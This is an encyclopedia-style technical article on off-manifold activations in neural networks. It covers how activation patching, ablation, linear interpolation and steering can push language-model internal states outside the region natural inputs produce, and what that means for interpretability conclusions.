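# Off-manifold activations produced by linear interpolation and patching in neural networks

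## Activations, patching and the region a network normally occupies

An off-manifold activation is an internal state of a neural network that lies outside the region its ordinary inputs produce. Researchers create such states, often unintentionally, when they edit a network's activations to find out what they do. Such editing is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The conclusions researchers draw from it depend on the edited network still working roughly as the unedited one does.

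In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations (the numbers it holds internally) late in the computation. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day. The seven points lie roughly on a loop in calendar order, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday, and Thursday on the far side. Suppose a researcher interrupts the model as it is about to answer "Friday" and replaces its activations with a point halfway between Friday and Saturday. The model will still produce an output, but how much that output reveals depends on whether any prompt would ever have produced those activations, which can't be determined from the loop alone.

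### What the network holds, and where

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a vector, or list, of several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. Because the blocks add to this vector rather than replacing it, an edit at an early layer carries through to all later layers.

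A normalisation layer rescales the residual stream before it enters each block. In Llama models, this layer divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling an activation's length therefore barely changes the next block's input, but it reduces the relative weight of whatever later blocks add. Because length and direction matter in different ways, there is no single obvious measure of how far an activation is from normal.

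Natural activations are those that ordinary inputs produce when nobody intervenes. A centroid is the average of the activations that share an answer or a class, such as all those from prompts whose correct answer is Wednesday. It may not match the activation from any individual prompt.

### Ways of changing an activation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The patch can replace the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and position, or only the output of a single block.

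Subspace patching is finer. The researcher chooses k directions, stacks them as the orthonormal columns of a matrix R (columns of length one, at right angles to each other), and computes

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the activation from the original prompt and h_c is the activation from the other, "counterfactual" prompt. Patching replaces the part of h_o that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part of h_c and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns R by adjusting the directions until patching along them changes the output as a hypothesised variable predicts.

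Linear interpolation takes points (1−t)a + tb on the line between two activations a and b, with t running from 0 to 1. Linear steering adds a fixed vector to an activation. This vector is very often the difference between two class averages, in which case steering from one average to the other is interpolation along the line between them.

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average over some dataset, and resample ablation inserts the value from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that resample ablation needs averaging over many such replacements to give a meaningful result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, since there's no reason to expect a component's output to be zero by default. *Transformer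 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers means and resampled values because they keep the model closer to its usual activations than zeros or random noise do. A mean can still differ from every usual activation, just as the mean of seven points on a loop sits in the middle of the loop, away from all seven.

### Why intervene at all

A pattern can be visible in a network's activations and have little to do with how the network gets its answer. For example, activations for weekdays and months form circles, but Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding in ordinary base ten, 6 + 8 = 14, and turning the 14 into February in later layers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used patches to test whether the model instead moves six steps round the circle of months, and found that it does not.

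The evidence comes from moving the intermediate result between tasks, since inspecting the circle would not have revealed it. Patching the relevant subspace from month questions into plain addition prompts made the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high), and it never output a month. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle could not be found reliably until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

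But this evidence depends on how the activations were edited. In a further experiment, Feucht and colleagues steered the sum directly by scaling the edited components to ten times the size measured in the original run. They suggest that needing such a large factor may mean these components alone do not fully override the later computation. The model may also never reach a tenfold value by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to fifteen. They explain that all such work assumes the states an intervention creates are realistic for the model, an assumption that often goes untested.

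### Four things that go by the name "manifold"

Testing this requires defining what counts as realistic, but the terms used are ambiguous. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth space that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. In discussions of activations, the word can mean at least four things.

The strictest definition of this region is the support, which is, loosely, the set of all activations that some input could produce. Grant and colleagues call an edited activation "divergent" if it is supposed to represent class K but falls outside S_K, the support of activations from inputs of class K.

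Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly every edited activation, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows. Prompts are finite strings drawn from a finite vocabulary, so the activations they produce form a countable set of points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that a steered activation almost surely falls outside this set, meaning with probability one over the random draw of the model's initial weights. The result holds for random steering vectors and for differences of class averages. The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, so it does not cover the coarse rounding in quantised models. A more important limit is that it counts an activation as unreachable whether it is very close to a natural one or far from all of them. Researchers who edit activations usually want to know how close the result is to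 a natural one, a question the paper leaves to future work.

The high-density region is a less strict criterion. It includes all points where the probability density of natural activations is above a chosen threshold, so a tiny displacement usually doesn't move an activation outside it. However, using this criterion requires estimating a density in thousands of dimensions and choosing the threshold, and activations from a rare but genuine input can fall below it.

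A third meaning is a fitted surface, and "activation manifold" is best kept for this one. Wurgaft and colleagues compress the activations to 64 dimensions and draw a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through seven centroids, one for each weekday. The rest of the curve is interpolated. Goodfire, whose researchers worked on both the steering and the arithmetic papers, lists curved shapes reported in other domains in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), including colours and, in models of genomes, the tree of life. A smooth fit does not establish that the stretches between data points represent anything in the network. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call the belief that they do the "continuous manifold assumption". They looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between weekdays and found seven clusters with little sign of anything in between. Weekdays are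 a discrete concept, so the result might be different for colour, which they leave untested.

Last comes the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of natural activations:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and all of them summing to 1

The convex hull of a set of natural activations is the region enclosed by an imaginary elastic sheet pulled tight around them. It contains every line segment between two natural activations, so linear interpolation between them can never leave the hull, even if the midpoint is unlike any natural activation. For example, if the natural activations lie on a circle, the hull is the whole disc, including the middle, where there are no natural activations.

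A claim that an edit "stays on the manifold" may be true in one of these senses and false in another. The midpoint between the Monday and Thursday centroids is inside the hull of the seven centroids but well away from the fitted curve. It is almost certainly outside the literal support and probably in a thinly populated area, though the density there needs measuring. The point on the fitted curve halfway between Friday and Saturday is on the fitted surface by construction, but it will generally lie outside the hull, because a closed curve through seven points bulges outwards between them.

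### A real vector in the wrong place

All four meanings concern a vector in isolation, but a network never processes one that way. Attention draws on other positions, and later blocks add to the output of earlier ones. An edited state can therefore be unnatural in two ways. The vector may be one that no input produces, or it may come from a real prompt but never occur in the context where it is placed. For example, when a patch copies a Louvre activation into one position of the Colosseum prompt, the other positions still contain information about the Colosseum.

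*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model's performance. The first is deletion, which removes information the model needed. The second, which Li and Janson call spoofing, occurs when the new value inserts different information. The model may then treat the input as if it were a different one, or the inserted information may conflict with what the untouched components carry, which can push later activations into states that never arose in training.

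To separate the effect of removing information from that of spoofing, optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. One test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

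The resampling figure is the surprising one. Every value that resample ablation inserts is a genuine activation, yet by this measure it did more excess harm than the mean, which perhaps no prompt ever produces. Coming from a real prompt is evidently not enough to make a vector a safe replacement. (The figures do not isolate conflict with the context, however. They also include cases where the model simply took the input for another legitimate one, and there is nothing off-manifold about that.)

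Context can strongly affect where a weekday's activation lies. In web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scatter around their centroid by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. Most of that scatter comes from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together, and subtracting this shared shift reduced it to 0.23. A point between Tuesday and Wednesday might therefore be a typical activation for Tuesday after one opening phrase but match no weekday after another, at least in the two-dimensional plane where they measured.

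Grant and colleagues define a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that stays inactive on natural activations in a given context but influences the output under an intervention. A unit that is regularly active on French text could therefore still be a hidden pathway in an English prompt. Matching one activation vector exactly also doesn't make the rest of the run match. Mishra and colleagues consider a steering vector chosen so that the edited activation equals one from another prompt, and they prove that the two runs almost surely diverge at the next token.

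### Which inputs count?

A more basic doubt is whether "on-manifold" has a definite meaning. Nobody can list every activation that inputs can produce, so researchers run a sample of inputs, record where the activations fall, and infer the rest. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a point's absence from the sample is weak evidence that no input produces it. The evidence is arguably weaker still at later layers, where an activation may reflect an abstract feature that appears once in a million documents.

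The region a network normally occupies also depends on which inputs are sampled. Templated weekday questions, web pages and chat logs will produce activations in different regions, and what people type changes over time. It is less clear whether the sample should include adversarial prompts. A string of apparent nonsense engineered to make a model drop its safeguards is a real input, but it may produce activations far from any that web text produces. Safety researchers particularly want to understand the behaviour these prompts cause, which is a reason to include them, but including all of them makes it hard to say which activations are still outside the region.

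One could test whether an input can produce a particular edited activation by optimising the text of a prompt to bring its activation close to the edited one. Neither success nor failure would be conclusive. Optimisation over tokens is flexible enough that it may succeed with gibberish, which again raises the question of whether gibberish counts, and a failure may only mean that the search was poor. Another approach is to examine the network's mechanisms instead of its inputs. A computer program contains code that runs in normal use and code that would run only if somebody tampered with its memory, and explaining the program's normal output requires only the former. Something similar may well hold for neural networks, but there is no agreed way to divide a network into parts and check which ones are running.

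Despite these doubts, "off-manifold" is still usable as a relative term. Whether an activation is off-manifold can be tested once the researcher specifies which inputs count as normal, the layer and token position, the distance measure and the cut-off. For the Friday–Saturday edit, the claim might be that the edited activation, at layer 28 and the final token, is farther from its nearest natural neighbour than 99% of activations from fresh weekday questions are from theirs. The same edit could fall within the normal range if the comparison sample were general web text.

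## Why a straight line between two activations leaves the region

Anyone who expects the straight line between any two natural activations to stay inside the region that natural activations occupy is assuming that the region is convex. A set is convex if, for every pair of its points a and b, it also contains all the points (1−t)a + tb with t between 0 and 1. A solid ball is convex, while a hollow shell, a ring and a crescent are not. If the region isn't convex, the line between at least one pair of natural activations leaves it, though the lines between many other pairs may stay inside.

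Of the four things called a "manifold", only the convex hull is sure to contain the straight line between any two of its points. A fitted curve does so only if it is a straight segment. The high-density region may or may not do so.

### A chord across the week

Suppose that the loop of weekdays is a flat, perfect circle of radius r, with the seven days equally spaced. Neighbouring days are then 360/7, or about 51, degrees apart. The straight line between two days is a chord of the circle, and if the days are an angle θ apart, the chord's midpoint lies at a distance of

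r·cos(θ/2)

from the centre. (The line from the centre to the midpoint cuts θ in half and meets the chord at a right angle, so this is one side of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is r.)

The midpoint between neighbouring days keeps 90% of the radius, which drops to 62% for days two apart. Tuesday and Friday are three apart, about 154 degrees, and their midpoint keeps only 22%. This is the largest loss for any two days of the week, since four days forward is the same as three days back. Most of the loss comes early, with the radius already down to 54% a quarter of the way from Tuesday to Friday.

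Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along such lines in 50 steps, and they describe the line as cutting through the manifold's interior. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday lies in the direction of the gap between Wednesday and Thursday, as seen from the centre, as it should. But it is 0.81 radii from those two days and 1.22 radii from Sunday, the farthest day, so it isn't close to any day.

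Real activations do not sit exactly on a curve, so these shortfalls need comparing with the scatter for a single weekday. Gupta and colleagues measured that scatter as 0.65 of the radius, or 0.23 without the shift due to context. The neighbours' midpoint falls short of the circle by 0.10, which is small compared with either figure. The Tuesday–Friday midpoint falls short by 0.78, more than three times the smaller figure. Interpolation can therefore be fairly mild for one pair of days and drastic for another.

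### What happens to length

The radius of the loop is a distance from the loop's centre. An activation's norm, or length, is its distance from zero, and it behaves differently. Take two vectors of equal norm n with cosine similarity ρ (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles). The squared norm of their midpoint is (n² + n² + 2ρn²)/4, so the midpoint's norm is

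n·√((1+ρ)/2)

This is the chord formula again, with the circle now centred on zero. At ρ = 0 the midpoint has 71% of the endpoints' norm, and at ρ = 0.9 it has 97%.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between activations to find regions where the output hardly changes. They give a reason for thinking that straight lines stay near real activations. They write that normalisation layers keep activations close to a hypersphere (the surface of a ball in many dimensions), and that most linear interpolations between two activations also stay close to it because the dimension is high.

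The second step looks wrong as stated, because high dimension makes it less likely to hold. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) notes that the cosine similarity between random unit vectors concentrates near zero, with a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions. OLMo-7B, one of the models Janiak and colleagues tested, has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical size would be about 0.016. If its activations pointed in random directions, midpoints would have about 71% of the usual norm, and only about a tenth of the line at each end would stay within 10% of that usual norm.

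The claim could still be true, because activations do not point in random directions. If they share a large common component, their cosine similarity ρ may be high. The midpoint stays within 5% of the usual norm only if ρ is at least 0.81. The claim therefore depends on how similar a model's activations are at the layer in question, which has to be measured and can't be inferred from the dimension.

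The first step is also doubtful, because normalisation rescales only what enters a block and nothing forces the residual stream itself to have a constant norm. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that norms were fairly concentrated at middle and later layers in Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more at most layers in Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Janiak and colleagues mostly edited activations after the first layer, where the case for a constant norm is weaker.

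Even if both steps held, staying near the hypersphere would be weak evidence that an interpolated activation is still in the region. Suppose that the Tuesday and Friday activations have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.9, because most of each vector has nothing to do with weekdays and is the same in both. The loop's radius is then about 23% of the norm. At the midpoint, the shared part is unchanged and the weekday part shrinks to 22% of the loop's radius, as before. A researcher who checked only the norm would see a 3% drop, even though 78% of the weekday signal had gone.

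The next normalisation layer makes up for the 3% and does nothing about the 78%, because dividing a vector by its length doesn't change which way it points. In this example it scales the midpoint up slightly, which takes the weekday part from 22% of its radius to 23%. (OLMo's version also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. That removes one fixed direction and would not restore the missing weekday signal either.)

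Normalisation does not fully undo a loss of length, because the residual stream itself stays short. At ρ = 0, the next block's output is about 1.4 times as large relative to the stream as usual.

### Going past the endpoints

A point between two vectors is never longer than the longer of them. Beyond the endpoints the opposite happens. If a and b have equal norms, the point (1−t)a + tb has

√(1 − 2t(1−t)(1−ρ))

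times that norm. The subtracted term is positive between the endpoints and negative outside them. At ρ = 0, going as far past b as b is from a (t = 2) makes the vector 2.24 times as long.

Linear steering with a large coefficient also moves the activation out of the region. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and three times as long, the sum is 3.16 times as long as the original. Normalisation brings the length back down by shrinking both parts by the same factor, so the new direction dominates and the original activation contributes only 32% of what it did before. Interpolation, by contrast, cancels the differences between the endpoints and keeps what they share.

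### Keeping the length constant

One response to shrinking midpoints is to follow an arc instead of a chord. Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, does this with the formula

slerp(t; a, b) = [sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω]·a + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·b

where Ω is the angle between a and b. For unit vectors, as *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves, the result has length one at every t and its angle from a is exactly tΩ. The endpoints must not be opposite each other, because then there is no single shortest arc.

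Spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line, came to neural networks through image generators. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) took the formula from a 1985 paper by Shoemake on animating rotations. Its generators turned a random vector, often drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, into a picture. In 100 dimensions, nearly all such vectors have a length close to 10, with a standard deviation below 1. Two of them are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the average. Images generated from the middle of straight lines were weaker than those from the middle of arcs.

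Slerp works well there because a standard Gaussian favours no direction, so essentially the only thing wrong with the midpoint is its length. If a and b are independent samples, (a+b)/√2 is distributed exactly like a fresh sample. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) justifies slerp for one type of image generator on the grounds that its vectors concentrate near a hypersphere. This reasoning doesn't carry over to activations in a language model, where some directions correspond to natural activations and most presumably don't.

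Even for image generators, the right length isn't always enough. White warned of dead zones, which the random distribution covers but training did not. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) scaled vectors with all coordinates equal to the most likely length. Two image generators failed on these vectors, although ordinary random samples rescaled to the same length gave realistic pictures. Another of their examples counts against defining the natural region by density. The centre of a Gaussian has a far higher probability density than any realistic sample, yet it also produces a failed image. The high-density region of a Gaussian is a convex solid ball, but nearly all the samples lie in a thin, non-convex shell.

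Slerp barely helps in the weekday example. The arc from Tuesday to Friday stays on the hypersphere, but its midpoint is the chord's midpoint scaled back to full length, so the weekday part again has 23% of its radius. Any chord and its arc pass through the same directions at slightly different speeds, so once a normalisation layer has removed length, the next block receives the same sequence of vectors from either path. Slerp around the loop's own centre would avoid this problem, but it requires knowing where the loop is.

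Language-model researchers still use slerp. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) uses it to blend two vectors and feeds the result back into a diffusion language model (one that fills in masked text over several passes). The paper explains that it uses slerp because straight blends shrink. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) builds a transformer variant that keeps its internal activations on a unit hypersphere throughout. Natural activations in such a model all have length one, as do unnatural ones made by slerp.

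Evidence from steering also suggests that an activation's length matters but is not sufficient on its own. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length did little better than guessing. They then rotated activations towards a concept direction while keeping their length fixed. When the rotation was strong (a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the concept), models predicted ordinary text better if the vector was also made 20% longer, the largest increase they tried.

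They suggest the extra length leaves more room for other information, but normalisation removes nearly all of that length before the next block. The gain seems more likely to come from later blocks' additions being smaller relative to the longer vector. Either way, keeping the norm at its natural value was not the best choice once the direction had changed a lot.

### Why activations form curves in the first place

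Natural activations often form curves, so a straight line between two of them can leave the region they occupy. If they filled a solid, roughly convex region, the line would mostly stay inside it. There are several explanations of why they often form curves.

One starts from the text a model learns from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, looked at how often two month names appear near each other, compared with chance. To a good approximation this depends only on how many months apart they are. In a table of these values, each row is then the row above shifted along by one. Word-embedding models, which give each word a single vector on the basis of such counts, learn the table's leading eigenvectors (the patterns that account for most of it), and for a table of this kind those are sine and cosine waves.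 A month at angle x round the year gets the coordinates

a₁cos x, a₁sin x, a₂cos 2x, a₂sin 2x, a₃cos 3x, …

The first two components place the months on a circle. The later components have smaller amplitudes and complete two or more cycles a year, adding ripples to the circle. Sequences that do not wrap around, such as historical years, form open rippled curves.

Even after Karkada and colleagues removed all the month–month entries from statistics for English Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, so information about the time of year is spread across much of the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues' proofs cover only word embeddings. Activations in large language models match the predicted shapes well, but that is an empirical finding, and unlike word embeddings, these activations can also change with context.

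Activations can trace a curve for a quantity that no word in the text names, and word statistics do not obviously explain such curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages.

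The proposed explanation is that a curve lets the model distinguish neighbouring counts without using many dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight ray, spaced widely enough to tell 41 from 42, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Normalisation would then squeeze the ray, since a ray covers at most 180 degrees of direction however long it is. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them perfectly but would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping the norms similar. It also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one curve onto another, whereas on a single line a linear map can only stretch and shift.

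Because of this bending, some pairs of counts have negative cosine similarity, which puts their midpoints below the 71% mark. The curvature is easy to overlook. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, reaches an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so one could conclude that the counts lie on a line.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a related reason for curvature that applies to any continuous quantity z. Much of what one layer passes to the next is a weighted sum of coordinates. If z is represented along a straight line, every such sum is a linear function of z, so none can be high for middle values and low at both ends. Bending the line into more dimensions makes more functions available. In their construction, a curve on the unit hypersphere needs p+2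 dimensions for weighted sums to produce every polynomial in z up to order p. This shows why curvature would be useful, but not that it arose for that reason.

They also prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby points falls smoothly with the distance between the values they represent, then length along the curve is proportional to that distance. In GPT-2 small, this relationship fitted the years of the twentieth century well (correlation 0.99) after they put the years on a logarithmic scale that gives recent ones more space. The relationship doesn't hold for straight lines between distant points, so the midpoint of such a line need not represent the year halfway between its endpoints.

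### Ripples and the empty middle

These explanations suggest that the flat circle understates how far a straight line strays from the curve. Modell and colleagues show that in Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, the loops for weekdays and months also vary in a third dimension that the usual two-dimensional plots don't show. The chord formula extends to these additional waves. For a wave that goes round n times, the component at the chord's midpoint is cos(nθ/2) times as large as at the curve's halfway point. Between neighbouring weekdays, that is 90% for the first wave, 62% for the second and 22% for the third. If the amplitudes were in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, about the fastest decline that Karkada and colleagues' formula allows, the midpoint would miss the halfway point by nearly 30% of the curve's overall radius, compared with 10% for the flat circle.

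One could reasonably object that the middle of the loop isn't unnatural. Modell and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues allow a feature to vary in strength, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the size of an activation's count component as the model's confidence in the count. On that view, the natural region includes scaled-down copies of the curve. For a flat circle, these copies fill the whole disc, which is convex, and the Tuesday–Friday midpoint is a weaker version of a point between Wednesday and Thursday.

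The ripples weaken this objection. At the Tuesday–Friday midpoint, the second wave is at 90% strength, but its sign is the opposite of its sign on the curve between Wednesday and Thursday. Scaling down can't reverse a sign, so the midpoint isn't a scaled-down version of that point or any other on the curve. The midpoint could still be natural in some other way, since a prompt that doesn't specify whether a meeting is on Tuesday or Friday might conceivably produce a mixture of the two. Finding out would require running such prompts.

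## How outputs change along a straight path

Measuring a network's output as t goes from 0 to 1 shows how its later layers respond to the points in between, including any that no prompt would produce. Janiak and colleagues did this with open-weight Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, building on earlier experiments with GPT-2.

In one experiment, researchers recorded the activations a and b that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. They then reran the first prompt, replacing a with a + t(b − a) at 50 evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1. For each t, they measured the L2 (straight-line) distance d(t) between the final layer's activation and its value in the unedited run, and divided it by d(1) so that every curve ends at 1. If the layers in between only multiplied by matrices and added constants, the curve would be a straight diagonal for any two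 prompts, so any bend must come from nonlinear operations in those layers.

In Qwen2-0.5B, dissimilar prompts gave curves that were flat at both ends with one sharp jump between. One such pair was a sentence about a house ending in "was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". Pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that dissimilar prompts fall in different regions while similar ones probably share one.

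The claim about similar prompts is less certain. Dividing by d(1) removes the total size of the change, so a straight curve shows that the output changed at a steady rate, but not that it changed little. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

### Size, training and depth

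The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In both families, the median curve was sharper in larger models. It was close to straight in untrained OLMo models and sharpened during training, though this levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B one. The median of each pair's steepest slope also rose, so the sharper median curve can't be explained only by the jumps in different pairs moving to the same value of t.

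Janiak and colleagues also mapped two-dimensional slices through three natural activations, colouring each point by how closely the model's output there resembled its outputs for the three activations. In OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly before training and formed solid patches with narrow borders afterwards.

Stable regions appear to be much larger than the polytopes of earlier research, which are cells of activation space where a network of simple threshold units is exactly linear. Along a path that seemed to cross one stable-region boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates (units that control what an MLP lets through) changed sign.

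When two prompts differ only in their last token, setting t = 1 reproduces the run on the second prompt exactly. When the prompts are unrelated, the earlier positions still hold activations from the first prompt, so even the endpoint is a natural activation in the wrong context. The median curves for unrelated prompts therefore combine the effects of interpolation and mismatched context.

The jumps are also not universal. Patching after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump near the middle. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception. They report curves only for models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the sharpening continues in much larger ones.

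### Plateaus around natural activations

An activation plateau is a stretch of a path along which a network's output barely changes. The idea came from an experiment on GPT-2 small by Heimersheim, with advice from Jake Mendel, in *Interim research report* (2024). Heimersheim took real activations from web text and random vectors drawn from a normal distribution, both as activations after the first layer, and rotated them in random directions. Heimersheim then measured the change in next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For real activations, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, while the random vectors showed no plateau.

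Heimersheim attributed the results to error correction. In the theory of superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and later layers need to suppress the resulting noise. A commenter objected that similar results should appear in any well-behaved model with linear features, with or without superposition. Heimersheim accepted that the results did not uniquely support his theory, but he thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain them. He also wrote that the plateau result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely off distribution.

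Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the jump occurs on 1,000 straight paths between pairs of real activations. The steepest change in the final layer came on average 52% of the way along, and mostly between 30% and 70%. They suggest that the model treats either activation as noise when it makes up less than about 30% of the mixture.

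When the target was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the steepest change came later, at 65% of the way along the path. The early part of these curves was a straight slope rather than flat, and on paths between real activations the curve departed from that slope about 30% of the way along.

If this account is right, a point 20% of the way along a line may give almost the same output as the starting activation even if no prompt produces that point. A stretch where the output barely changes is therefore evidence that the later layers are insensitive to movement along it, whether or not any prompt produces the activations there.

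### What a jump proves

It is tempting to take a sharp jump as the moment the activation leaves the natural region. But a jump in probability can arise without anything of the sort. Suppose that a model is choosing between two answers, and that the log-odds of the second (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the first's) rise steadily from −10 to +10 along the path. The second answer's probability is then

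p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(10 − 20t))

The probability of the second answer is 0.7% at t = 0.25, 12% at t = 0.4, 88% at t = 0.6 and 99.3% at t = 0.75. About three-quarters of the change happens in the middle fifth of the path, even though nothing happens there except that one answer overtakes the other. The curve would look the same if every activation on the path came from a real prompt.

Steering can work roughly like this, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement, after showing them up to 128 answers written in the voice of a persona such as a psychopath. They also added a difference-of-averages steering vector at various strengths. Their formula for the log-odds of answering in character is

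log-odds = k·m + c + g(N)

where m is the strength of the steering, c reflects the model's initial inclination, and g(N) grows with the number of examples N, but more slowly than N itself. Fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicted average probabilities in held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. It did about as well on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The formula failed at large steering strengths, where the answers drifted towards 50–50 even after many examples in character. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering without limit pushes the activation outside the region where the model's belief about the persona is defined. So the sharp change in behaviour in this experiment occurred within the range where steering worked normally, and the model probably lost any preference between answers when the activation left that region.

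Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and they note that it fits averages better than raw data. Averaging many abrupt switches at different steering strengths would also produce a smooth S-shaped curve, so these results do not show that log-odds rise in a straight line for every prompt.

KL divergence can create a plateau in a similar way. In the example above, the divergence of the edited probabilities from the original ones is only 0.13 at t = 0.4, but 2.1 at t = 0.6 and 10 at t = 1. When Giglemiani and colleagues edited GPT-2's activation after the final layer, with no later layers to affect the output, the KL curve still looked like a step. They suspected that the step came from KL divergence or from the softmax, which turns the model's scores (logits) into probabilities.

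This weakens the KL version of Heimersheim's comparison. A real activation that leads to a confident prediction would have a plateau for this reason alone, while a random one might not. However, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison using L2 distance at the final layer and still found flatter plateaus around real activations.

### Jumps before the softmax

The log-odds explanation does not apply to Janiak and colleagues' curves, because they measured the final activation before the softmax. For their three dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions, which is the log-odds of one token against the other. This difference followed much the same curve as the L2 distance, so the log-odds themselves jumped in those examples.

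If a and b have equal norms and are at right angles, normalisation alone does not explain a sharp jump. Normalisation layers respond mainly to direction, and the direction of the interpolated vector turns only twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle, 2025) tested this and other explanations in GPT-2 Large, using slerp paths rescaled so that the activation's length changes evenly from one end to the other. The plateaus remained, and they were almost unchanged in a version of the model from which other researchers had removed the normalisation layers. That version started out as an ordinary GPT-2, so a model trained without normalisation from the beginning might behave differently.

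Shinkle traced the plateaus to the MLPs. Holding every attention block's output at its average along the path had little effect on the plateaus, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed them completely. The jump also became gradually sharper as the number of layers between the edit and the measurement increased.

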